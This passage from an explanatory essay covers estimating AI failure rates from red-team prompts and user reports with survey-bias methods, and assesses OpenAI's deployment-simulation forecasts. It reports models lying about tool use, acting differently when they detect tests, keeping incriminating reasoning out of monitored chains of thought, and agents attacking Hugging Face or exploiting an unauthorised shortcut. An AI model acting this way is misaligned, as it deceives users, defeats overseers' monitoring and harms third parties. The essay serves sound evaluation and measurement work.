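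Red-team testers adapt too, so an estimate made early in a campaign may be too low in the same way. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that account for adaptive bias in fuzzing. Even if someone modified them for human testers, the estimators would still give the chance that the next test prompt reveals a new failure, because fuzzing research measures risk over the inputs the tester generates, not those users send.

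## How far a wrong assumption about selection moves the answer

Reweighting and prediction both assume that selection is ignorable. An analyst can't check this from the records alone, because they contain only the turns or prompts that were selected. Without outside data, the analyst can still do a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the assumption by stated amounts and seeing how much the estimate moves. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* notes that those amounts come from subjective guesses or comparable studies.

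### The error as a product of three factors

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into three factors. As before, *S* marks the turns in the records and *Y* the failures. Let *f* be the share of the traffic in the records, which is also the mean of *S*. The failure rate in the records is mean(*S* × *Y*)/*f*, so

rate in the records − true rate = [mean(*S* × *Y*) − *f* × mean(*Y*)] / *f* = Cov(*S*, *Y*) / *f*.

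A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *S* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). If *r* is the correlation between *S* and *Y*, and σ is the standard deviation of *Y*, then

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Meng calls *r* the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if failures are more likely than harmless turns to enter the records, and it is zero on average under simple random sampling. The second factor shrinks as the records cover more of the traffic, and the third measures how much the outcome varies. Like Meng's identity for weighted rates, the formula holds however the records were selected, provided the labels are correct.

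In the invented example, users send 10,091 reports about 10 million turns, so the second factor is about 31.5. With a true rate of 48 failures per 100,000 turns, σ is 0.0219. The rate estimated from the reports is 0.903 percentage points too high, so *r* is 0.00903/(31.5 × 0.0219), or 0.013. This correlation makes the estimate about twenty times the true rate, although most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small.

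Part of the reason is that failures and reports are both rare, which limits the values *r* can take. By Meng's formula for these limits, *r* would be −0.0007 if users reported none of the 4,800 failures and 0.69 if they reported all of them. Whether a value of *r* counts as small therefore depends on that range.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, approximately *f*/((1 − *f*)*r*²). For the reports this is 5.9, so by mean squared error they estimate the failure rate no better than about six random turns would. This measure is a little odd for rare failures, because six random turns would contain no failures 99.7% of the time, and the resulting estimate of zero would be closer to 48 than the reports' 951 is. The squared error comes from the rare sample that does contain a failure and puts the rate at one in six.

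More reports would only make the wrong rate look more certain, a problem Meng sums up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the product had ten times the traffic and users reported at the same rates, the effective sample size would still be about six, but the usual 95% interval would narrow from 0.76–1.14% to 0.89–1.01%. Both intervals are far from the true 0.048%. Measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, the error is *r* × √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the population size, so it would grow from 41 to 131.

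Since the analyst doesn't know *r*, a simple sensitivity analysis tries several values. The last column translates each one into something easier to judge.

| Assumed correlation | Implied failures per 100,000 turns | Share of failures that users report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951 | 0.1% |
| 0.0022 | 480 | 0.2% |
| 0.013 | 48 | 2% |
| 0.043 | 4.8 | 20% |

### Surveys that could be checked

An analyst can calculate *r* once the truth is known, for example after an election. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate of Trump's support no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

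In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The last column allows for a 5% error in that count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
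| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 14–20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 | 11–17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 1–7 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on the published chart, although its effective sample size in April was below 10. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, includes the comment that this looks paradoxical only because the error bars account for sampling error alone.

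Both large surveys started with random draws. Delphi–Facebook drew from Facebook's active users, and the Census Bureau drew from households for which it had a phone number or email address. They lost the benefit of random sampling because the people who were on those lists and chose to answer were not representative of the population. Reweighting did not restore that benefit, and the Census survey still overestimated uptake by more than ten points after weighting its answers by age, sex, education and race.

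The errors had been only a few percentage points in January. Bradley and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a growing correlation between being vaccinated and appearing in the data. A developer who measured *r* for one month's user reports and used it to correct the next month's reports could therefore get the correction wrong. Delphi–Facebook's organisers had advised using their survey for comparisons rather than for estimating levels, but in March its ranking of the states by vaccine uptake agreed only weakly with the official one, though the agreement was much better by May.

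Studies in other countries also found large errors. For India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports average errors of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found errors from −10.7 to +17.8 percentage points. The median size of the errors was 9.8 points. Because errors can go in either direction, an analyst who knows that a survey is biased may not know whether its estimates are too high or too low.

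These surveys asked people about something roughly half of them had done, so their correlations can't be applied to rare failures of an AI system. They do show that careful organisations with huge samples can be badly wrong even when their standard confidence intervals are narrow.

### Bounds with no assumption about selection

The true failure rate is an average of two rates:

true rate = *f* × (rate in the records) + (1 − *f*) × (rate outside the records).

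The records show the first rate but not the second, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Substituting those two extremes gives *worst-case bounds*, which require correct labels and a known *f* but no assumption about selection.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the idea to a mid-2024 poll of 1,532 American voters, which had a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose either Trump or Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result becomes 50.1% ± 49.3%. This margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, so it includes bias as well as sampling error.

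Assumptions about the non-respondents narrow the range. If between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. The modest-looking assumption that their support for him was 0 to 10 points below the respondents' changes the estimate to 49.5% ± 5.1%, which turns a clear lead into a tie.

An analyst can build up assumptions about the invented user reports in the same way. Each row of the table includes the assumptions from the rows above it.

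| Assumption added | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 to 99,900 |
| Users are at least as likely to report a failure as a harmless turn | 0.96 to 951 |
| Users report between 1% and 10% of failures | 9.6 to 96 |

The lower bound in the first row is the 96 failures that users reported. The second assumption would be false for flattery or anything else that users tend to like, even though it sounds safe. The third needs outside evidence, such as a study in which a grader reads a random sample of turns and checks which of the failures users had reported.

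Worst-case bounds are useless for red-team prompts. None of the prompts are in the traffic, so *f* is zero and the bounds run from 0 to 100%.

### Measuring the departure from ignorable selection

Another approach is to include the departure from random selection in the statistical model. Copas and Li (1997), in *Inference for Non‐random Samples*, add a parameter θ to some simple models, including one for surveys in which people skip questions. θ measures how non-random the selection is, and it is zero in a randomised study. Copas and Li examine how well the data support different values of θ and how much the conclusions change when θ is slightly above or below zero. Allowing for the bias makes estimates less certain and weakens the evidence for treatment effects, sometimes substantially.

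Any conclusion about θ from the data depends on the rest of the statistical model being right. For the red-team record, θ could be the logarithm of the ratio between a red-team prompt's chance of causing a failure and that of a user's turn of the same kind. Setting θ to zero treats the two chances as equal and gives the reweighted estimate of 290 per 100,000. If the red-team prompts are 10% more likely to cause a failure, the estimate falls to 264, so a small error in the assumption changes the estimate only slightly. But red teams try to make their prompts much harder than ordinary ones, so testing only small values of θ would make the estimate look less sensitive to the assumption than it may be.

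Roderick Little and colleagues have proposed an index that uses recorded features to judge how large the bias could be. The analyst first combines the features into a single score that predicts the outcome. Let *d* be the difference between the average score in the records and in the population, in standard deviations, and let *c* be the correlation between the score and the outcome within the records. In standard deviations of the outcome, the bias is

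*d* × [φ + (1 − φ)*c*] / [φ*c* + (1 − φ)].

The parameter φ runs from 0 to 1, and the data don't determine its value. At 0, selection depends only on the score and is ignorable, so the bias is *d* × *c*. At 1, selection depends only on the outcome, and the bias is *d*/*c*. Little and colleagues suggest reporting the results for 0 and 1 as a range and using 0.5 as a central value, where the bias is *d*. The formula assumes that the score and the outcome follow bell curves.

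The tricky health questions show the difficulty with rare failures. Half of the red team's health questions are tricky, compared with 5% of users', so *d* is 0.9. All eight failures are on tricky questions, but *c* is only 0.14 because the system answers 96% of tricky questions correctly. With φ at 0, the index removes 1.8 percentage points from the red team's failure rate of 2%, which gives the true rate of 0.2%. With φ at 0.5, it removes 12.6 points, which puts the corrected rate below zero.

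A related index for yes-or-no outcomes avoids impossible rates, but a feature that predicts the outcome weakly is still little help in estimating how biased the records are. For rare failures, even an excellent feature may have a low correlation with the outcome.

### How much harder the prompts would have to be

A *tipping-point analysis* finds how wrong the assumption must be to change a conclusion. Suppose the model fails *k* times as often on red-team prompts of every kind as on users' turns of the same kind. The reweighted estimate is then too high by a factor of *k*, and the corrected rate is 290/*k*.

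| Prompts fail this many times as often as comparable turns | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 290 |
| 2.9 | 100 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 10 | 29 |

The prompts would have to be about six times as hard as comparable traffic for the true rate to be 48. A real analyst wouldn't know the true rate and would choose one that matters for a decision. To claim fewer than 100 failures per 100,000 turns, for example, a developer would have to argue that the prompts are at least 2.9 times as hard. People who know how the red team worked can discuss that claim more easily than a correlation of 0.013.

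A single correction factor can also hide errors in individual categories. In the example, the red team's health questions are ten times as hard as users', and its attempts to get round refusals are five times as hard. Correcting each category separately gives 3,900 failures, or 39 per 100,000. The other 9 per 100,000 come from ordinary use, where the red team found no failures. A factor of six gives the right total only because its errors happen to cancel. It overestimates failures on health questions by about 1,300 and underestimates them by 900 in ordinary use and by about 300 in attempts to get round refusals.

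The red team saw no failures in its hundred ordinary prompts, and multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero, so ordinary use needs its own analysis. The upper bound on the failure rate for those prompts is 2.95%, which would alone add about 2,660 failures per 100,000 turns to the overall rate, nine times the whole reweighted estimate. If the red team's ordinary prompts were also six times as hard as users', the 2,660 would fall to about 440, still nine times the true overall rate.

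An analyst who varied only prompt difficulty might therefore report a range of 29 to 290 and miss the largest source of uncertainty. The range is also valid only if the prompts are at least as hard as real turns. If users have found a weakness that the red team never tested, *k* could be below 1 for that kind of turn.

### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

An engineer who asks for a failure rate and is told "somewhere between 29 and 2,950 per 100,000" may feel that the analysis was a waste of time, which is partly fair. If nobody can defend a limit on how much the prompts differ from traffic, the range is 0 to 100%, and the analyst should say that they can't estimate a rate from the record.

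A narrower interval doesn't mean the analyst knows more. The usual interval for the reweighted estimate, about 160 to 420, would be easier to use but excludes the true rate. Dominitz and Manski accept that a poll with a 1.4% response rate reveals little unless the pollster knows something about the people who didn't respond. They propose stating what the pollster does know and calculating the range that follows. That range is only as credible as the stated limits, and they chose the ten-point limit in their example to illustrate the method.

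Better limits can come from earlier data. Meng suggests using each state's correlations from 2016 as a starting point for the 2020 election. A developer could grade a random sample of one week's traffic, compare it with that week's red-team results and use the comparison to set limits for later weeks. The growing errors in the vaccine surveys are a reason to repeat the comparison often and to allow for more change than one week's data shows.

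A wide range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a developer would withdraw the system only above 5,000 failures per 100,000, every value up to 2,950 leads to the same decision. If the limit is 100, the red-team record isn't enough to decide, and reporting only the single figure of 290 would hide that.

A wide range also shows where more data would help. Nearly all of the width here comes from ordinary use, so writing more health questions would hardly narrow it. If a grader read 3,000 randomly drawn ordinary turns and found no failures, the most that ordinary use could add would fall from 2,660 to 90 per 100,000. In the example, the chance of finding no failures is 74%.

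### What a report should state

A reader can judge a failure rate estimated from selected records only if the report gives the population, how the records were selected, the assumption that connects the two, and the range of results under plausible versions of that assumption. For the red-team record, these four items might look like this.

| Item | Statement in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Population | All 10 million turns of the deployed system in one week |
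| Selection | A red team wrote 2,000 prompts to provoke failures and kept every attempt; 100 of the prompts were ordinary use |
| Assumption | Prompts fail between 1 and 10 times as often as users' turns of the same kind |
| Range | 29 to 290 failures per 100,000 turns, plus up to 2,660 from ordinary use, where the red team found none |

The report should also explain why the analyst chose 1 and 10 as the limits, because different limits would give a different range. It should state the sampling error in the red team's results separately, because the range of 29 to 290 doesn't include it.

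The range of possible answers belongs next to the headline figure. Dominitz and Manski describe a May 2024 *New York Times* article, headlined "Trump Leads in Five Key States", about polls in six states. Interviewers had called about 410,000 voters and spoken to 4,097. The article mentioned the response rate only briefly, near the end, and did not discuss how the people who never answered might differ from those who did.

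## Forecasts compared with what deployed models did

After a release, a developer can measure the failure rate and see how wrong an earlier forecast was. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and, retrospectively, for the two models before it. They made their forecasts from a random sample of past traffic and compared them with forecasts from prompts chosen because they had caused failures.

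### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, and keep each one with everything that came before it in the conversation.
2. Remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one in its place.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an automatic grader label each tracked kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
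5. After release, run the same grader on a random sample of the new model's traffic and compare.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was based on about 200,000 conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and January 2026. Williams and colleagues checked it against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

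Part of this inference is design-based because the first step draws conversations at random. The sample can therefore be used to estimate how often the grader would flag the new model's simulated replies across the old traffic, with a calculable margin of error. For example, a forecast of 12 per 100,000 from 200,000 conversations is based on about 24 flagged replies and has a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000.

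The random draw doesn't extend to the new model's own traffic. After release, the failure rate will be

Σ P(conversation after release) × P(failure given the conversation),

and the simulation uses the probabilities of conversations from before the release. It also measures failures in a simulated product. The forecast therefore needs a linking assumption, which is that users will bring the new model much the same conversations and that the model behaves in the simulation as it will in the product.

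Suppose a new model in the invented example fails on 0.1% of health questions instead of 0.2% and otherwise matches the old one. Replaying the week's traffic would give 3,850 failures, or 38.5 per 100,000, down from 48. But if word spreads that the new model is worth attacking and attempts to get round refusals double, they will cause 4,000 failures instead of 2,000. The real rate would then rise to about 58, and sampling more of the old traffic would not have revealed this.

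The simulation also replaces only the last reply in each conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### The two baselines

One baseline forecast is that each kind of failure will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. It takes no extra work and uses no information about the new model.

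The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, the test made of prompts that had caused failures. Williams and colleagues needed a way to convert its scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then put GPT-5.4's test score into it. This is a linking assumption in its plainest form, since it supposes that test and production rates will keep the relationship they had before. Each line has two coefficients and only three points.

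The forecast for sexual content was far too low. Among the three earlier models, those that failed the test more often had lower production rates, so the fitted line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 failed the test more often than any of them, so the line forecast a production rate of only 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was 110.2, the highest of the four.

For non-violent wrongdoing (helping with crimes such as fraud), the earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the test prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none. Because zero has no logarithm, a standard adjustment replaces it with a small positive number. That number was far below the earlier scores, and extending the line to it gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation had forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

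### Whether rates would rise or fall

Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict the direction of change. They compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any constant bias would cancel out. Three releases and the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7.

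The gap is partly due to one category, extremism. No model failed any of the test's prompts about it, so the test predicted no change all three times, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the test seven times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the test nine times, both little better than guessing.

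Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4. The other nine come from releases whose results were available before the study. Still, the ties are a weakness of the test. Extremist content became more common in production with GPT-5.4, rising from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, and a test on which every model scores perfectly can't detect that increase.

### How close the rates were

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

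| Behaviour | Actual rate | Simulation | Line from Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | not covered | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | not covered | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | not covered | 11.0 |

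The simulation was more accurate than the fitted line in six of the nine categories that had both forecasts. It did best on lying about tools, which became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and worst on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web.

To score the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues used a rule that rewards a forecaster for giving a high probability to what happened. If *p* is the forecast and *q* the rate measured after release, the penalty is

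−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

On average, a forecaster receives the lowest penalty by giving the true rate. For rare failures, the extra penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the true rate. Forecasting half the true rate therefore adds 100 times as large a penalty for a failure that occurs in 300 of every 100,000 turns as for one that occurs in 3.

By this rule, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66). The average depends largely on a few common failures. The simulation did much worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been the better one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation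 adds nothing, but it does not support the claim that the simulation beats a no-change forecast.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its error was smaller than that of the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly because the previous model's rate is off by exactly the factor by which the rate changed. Developers also don't know before release which categories will change, so they can't trust the simulation only for those.

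Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some kinds of failure are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses the previous model's rates.

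### Changes made after the first forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. Those forecasts didn't clearly beat either baseline (*p* = 0.64 against the previous rate and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before any team member looked at the production results. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006).

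After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the baselines. The code behind the Challenging Prompts forecasts had an error, and somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made both baselines stronger. The *p*-value against Challenging Prompts rose to 0.047, which means that 24 of the 512 possible ways to assign signs to the nine differences between the methods would favour the simulation at least as much as the actual results did.

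Both corrections counted against the team's own method, so it is unlikely that the team chose the analysis to flatter it. But they made the corrections after seeing the results, so they don't describe the second test as confirmatory. The simulation probably forecasts better than a line fitted to adversarial test scores, though the evidence covers only nine categories and one release.

Public accounts have been more favourable. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the later update to the simulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the results of 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 as 92% and 54%. Neither mentions that the forecasts did not improve overall on the previous model's rate.

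### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could replay its own conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations were then the same as in production, so any remaining gap came from the simulated environment. Comparing this replay with the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead. The two effects multiply:

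actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay of own traffic) × (replay of own traffic / forecast).

They can also cancel, if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast rested on about three flagged replies in 200,000, whereas the actual rate would have produced about 70.

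Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. This is plausible for a failure that depends on a browser tool. If they are right, the part of the method most like survey sampling worked fairly well, and the largest errors came from the software mismatch, which random sampling does not prevent.

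The mix of conversations still matters. While a single model was deployed, failure rates in a typical category varied more from week to week than they did from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues used a long window of past traffic to even out seasonal swings, but now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

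### Failures that nobody was tracking

A forecast for a list of known failures can't include new ones, so the method includes an audit step. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before anyone was looking for it. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that such an audit would have revealed the behaviour before the release.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns, and the audit of production traffic found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the total risk of missing one rises to 5%.

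This calculation assumes that the audit notices every behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for that is calculator hacking, which was common and already known to the researchers. A behaviour the audit can't recognise would go unnoticed in both the simulation and the production check. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

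### When the model can tell it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias any forecast based on a test, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will fail less often in testing than in deployment. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, since they lack most of the usual signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before replying, for remarks that it was being tested for alignment and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

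| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Remarks about an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 27% (alignment tests only) |

The separate copy judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, almost the same share as in real traffic. All three rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This is strong evidence that the replayed chats look like ordinary use to the model. The comparison doesn't measure how much evaluation awareness had distorted the older tests, because two tests can differ in many other ways.

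Ordinary problems can also lead a model to say it is being tested. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models do this when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that it happens in real use too.

Coding agents are harder to simulate. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files or contact other services, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing,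 when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so some of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may reflect Astra's own tendencies. OpenAI prefers to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's performance as a judge, which mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. But that measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can tell the sessions apart when asked, not whether Astra recognizes a simulation while working in it, which is the concern.

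### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's traffic, but they could replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors were volunteers who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The conversations are two to three years older than the traffic an auditor would want to forecast.

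Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Rates forecast from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

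The sample was drawn at random from WildChat, so it is representative only of WildChat's volunteers. The errors measured here show that, for these models and categories, those volunteers differed only modestly from today's ChatGPT users. Finding this out required data from outside WildChat.

An outside auditor also lacks the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without the chain of thought, though the difference was not statistically significant. Errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large. That makes sense, because someone who reads only the reply can't see the doubts the model left out.

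Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, give different figures for the same test. They put the average error for deception at 3.6 with the chain of thought and 4.0 without it. They also report that WildChat's errors were 1.86 times as large as those from production data, while the paper's figures give a ratio of 1.4. They attribute the differences to analysing additional models. They had five, including GPT-5 and the older o3, while the paper had three. Their list of categories is also slightly different, with 19 categories, including help with biological weapons. WildChat's error is an average, so it depends on which models and failures are included.

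More worryingly, they found that forecasts from WildChat had a wide range of error, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An auditor with a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would have to allow for a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This must be a different kind of average from their 3.6, which covers these six categories and two others. A few rates close to zero may have inflated the larger figure. The direction of the result is still believable, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting. Reweighting these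 conversations could not supply the missing long, tool-heavy sessions.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found something wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic developed, had been used to rank 11 of the same models, and the two rankings put them in nearly the same order. But nobody has compared either ranking with the other companies' production traffic, so the match shows only that the two tests agree. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the OpenAI model they used as a judge may favour OpenAI's own models.

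### Forecasts in later system cards

A *system card* is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. The cards contain forecasts, but so far OpenAI has not kept up with scoring them in later cards. Regular scoring would let readers build up a record of how reliable the forecasting method is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

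The fall in the harassment figure from 56 to 8.6 seems to come mostly from changes in how OpenAI measures, so it isn't evidence of a large improvement. When the July card compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, harassment is not among the significant changes. OpenAI says it had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against production. It promises to prioritize such checks in future cards.

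In the July card, OpenAI tests the environment by replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI forecast that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one comparison in ten would look significant by chance alone.

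These figures are also for the model without the filters and other safeguards around it. OpenAI said in the April card that it expected lower rates in the product.

The Astra card, from September, reports results on Challenging Prompts for disallowed content but gives no forecast for ChatGPT alongside them. Its simulation covers coding by OpenAI's employees. On 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious misbehaviour that a user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap at least this large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

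The result applies to tasks like those 54,218. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on very difficult hacking problems, which are not typical employee coding tasks. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems of this kind and planted an unauthorised shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI chose those problems to provoke failures, so this figure can't be used as a failure rate either. The two results show how much the rate depends on which tasks are sampled.

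### One developer and its own graders

All the published comparisons between simulations and production come from OpenAI. No one appears to have published an independent replication by early October 2026, and outsiders can't attempt a full one without private logs. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same checks on their own data. Until some do, it is unclear whether the errors would be similar for a product with different users or a different style of model.

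The study also used the same automatic grader for the forecasts and the outcomes. This is sensible for testing the simulation, because a difference between two graders would look like a forecasting error. However, forecasts and outcomes can still match when the grader makes the same mistake on both. If it misses half of all harassment, a forecast of 30 will match an outcome of 30 while the true rate is 60.

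The shared errors cancel in a comparison only if the grader is equally accurate on both models, which may be becoming less true. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour in Astra. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, including several that judge actions directly. Comparing a forecast with a production check would not show how much of the fall it explains if both rely on the same monitor.

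The study also filters traffic the same way for the forecasts and the deployment data, so a close match between them is weak evidence about the traffic it left out, such as business accounts. A developer could test forecasts for one excluded group with fairly little work by simulating that group's traffic, if its customers consent, and grading a random sample of the real replies by hand.
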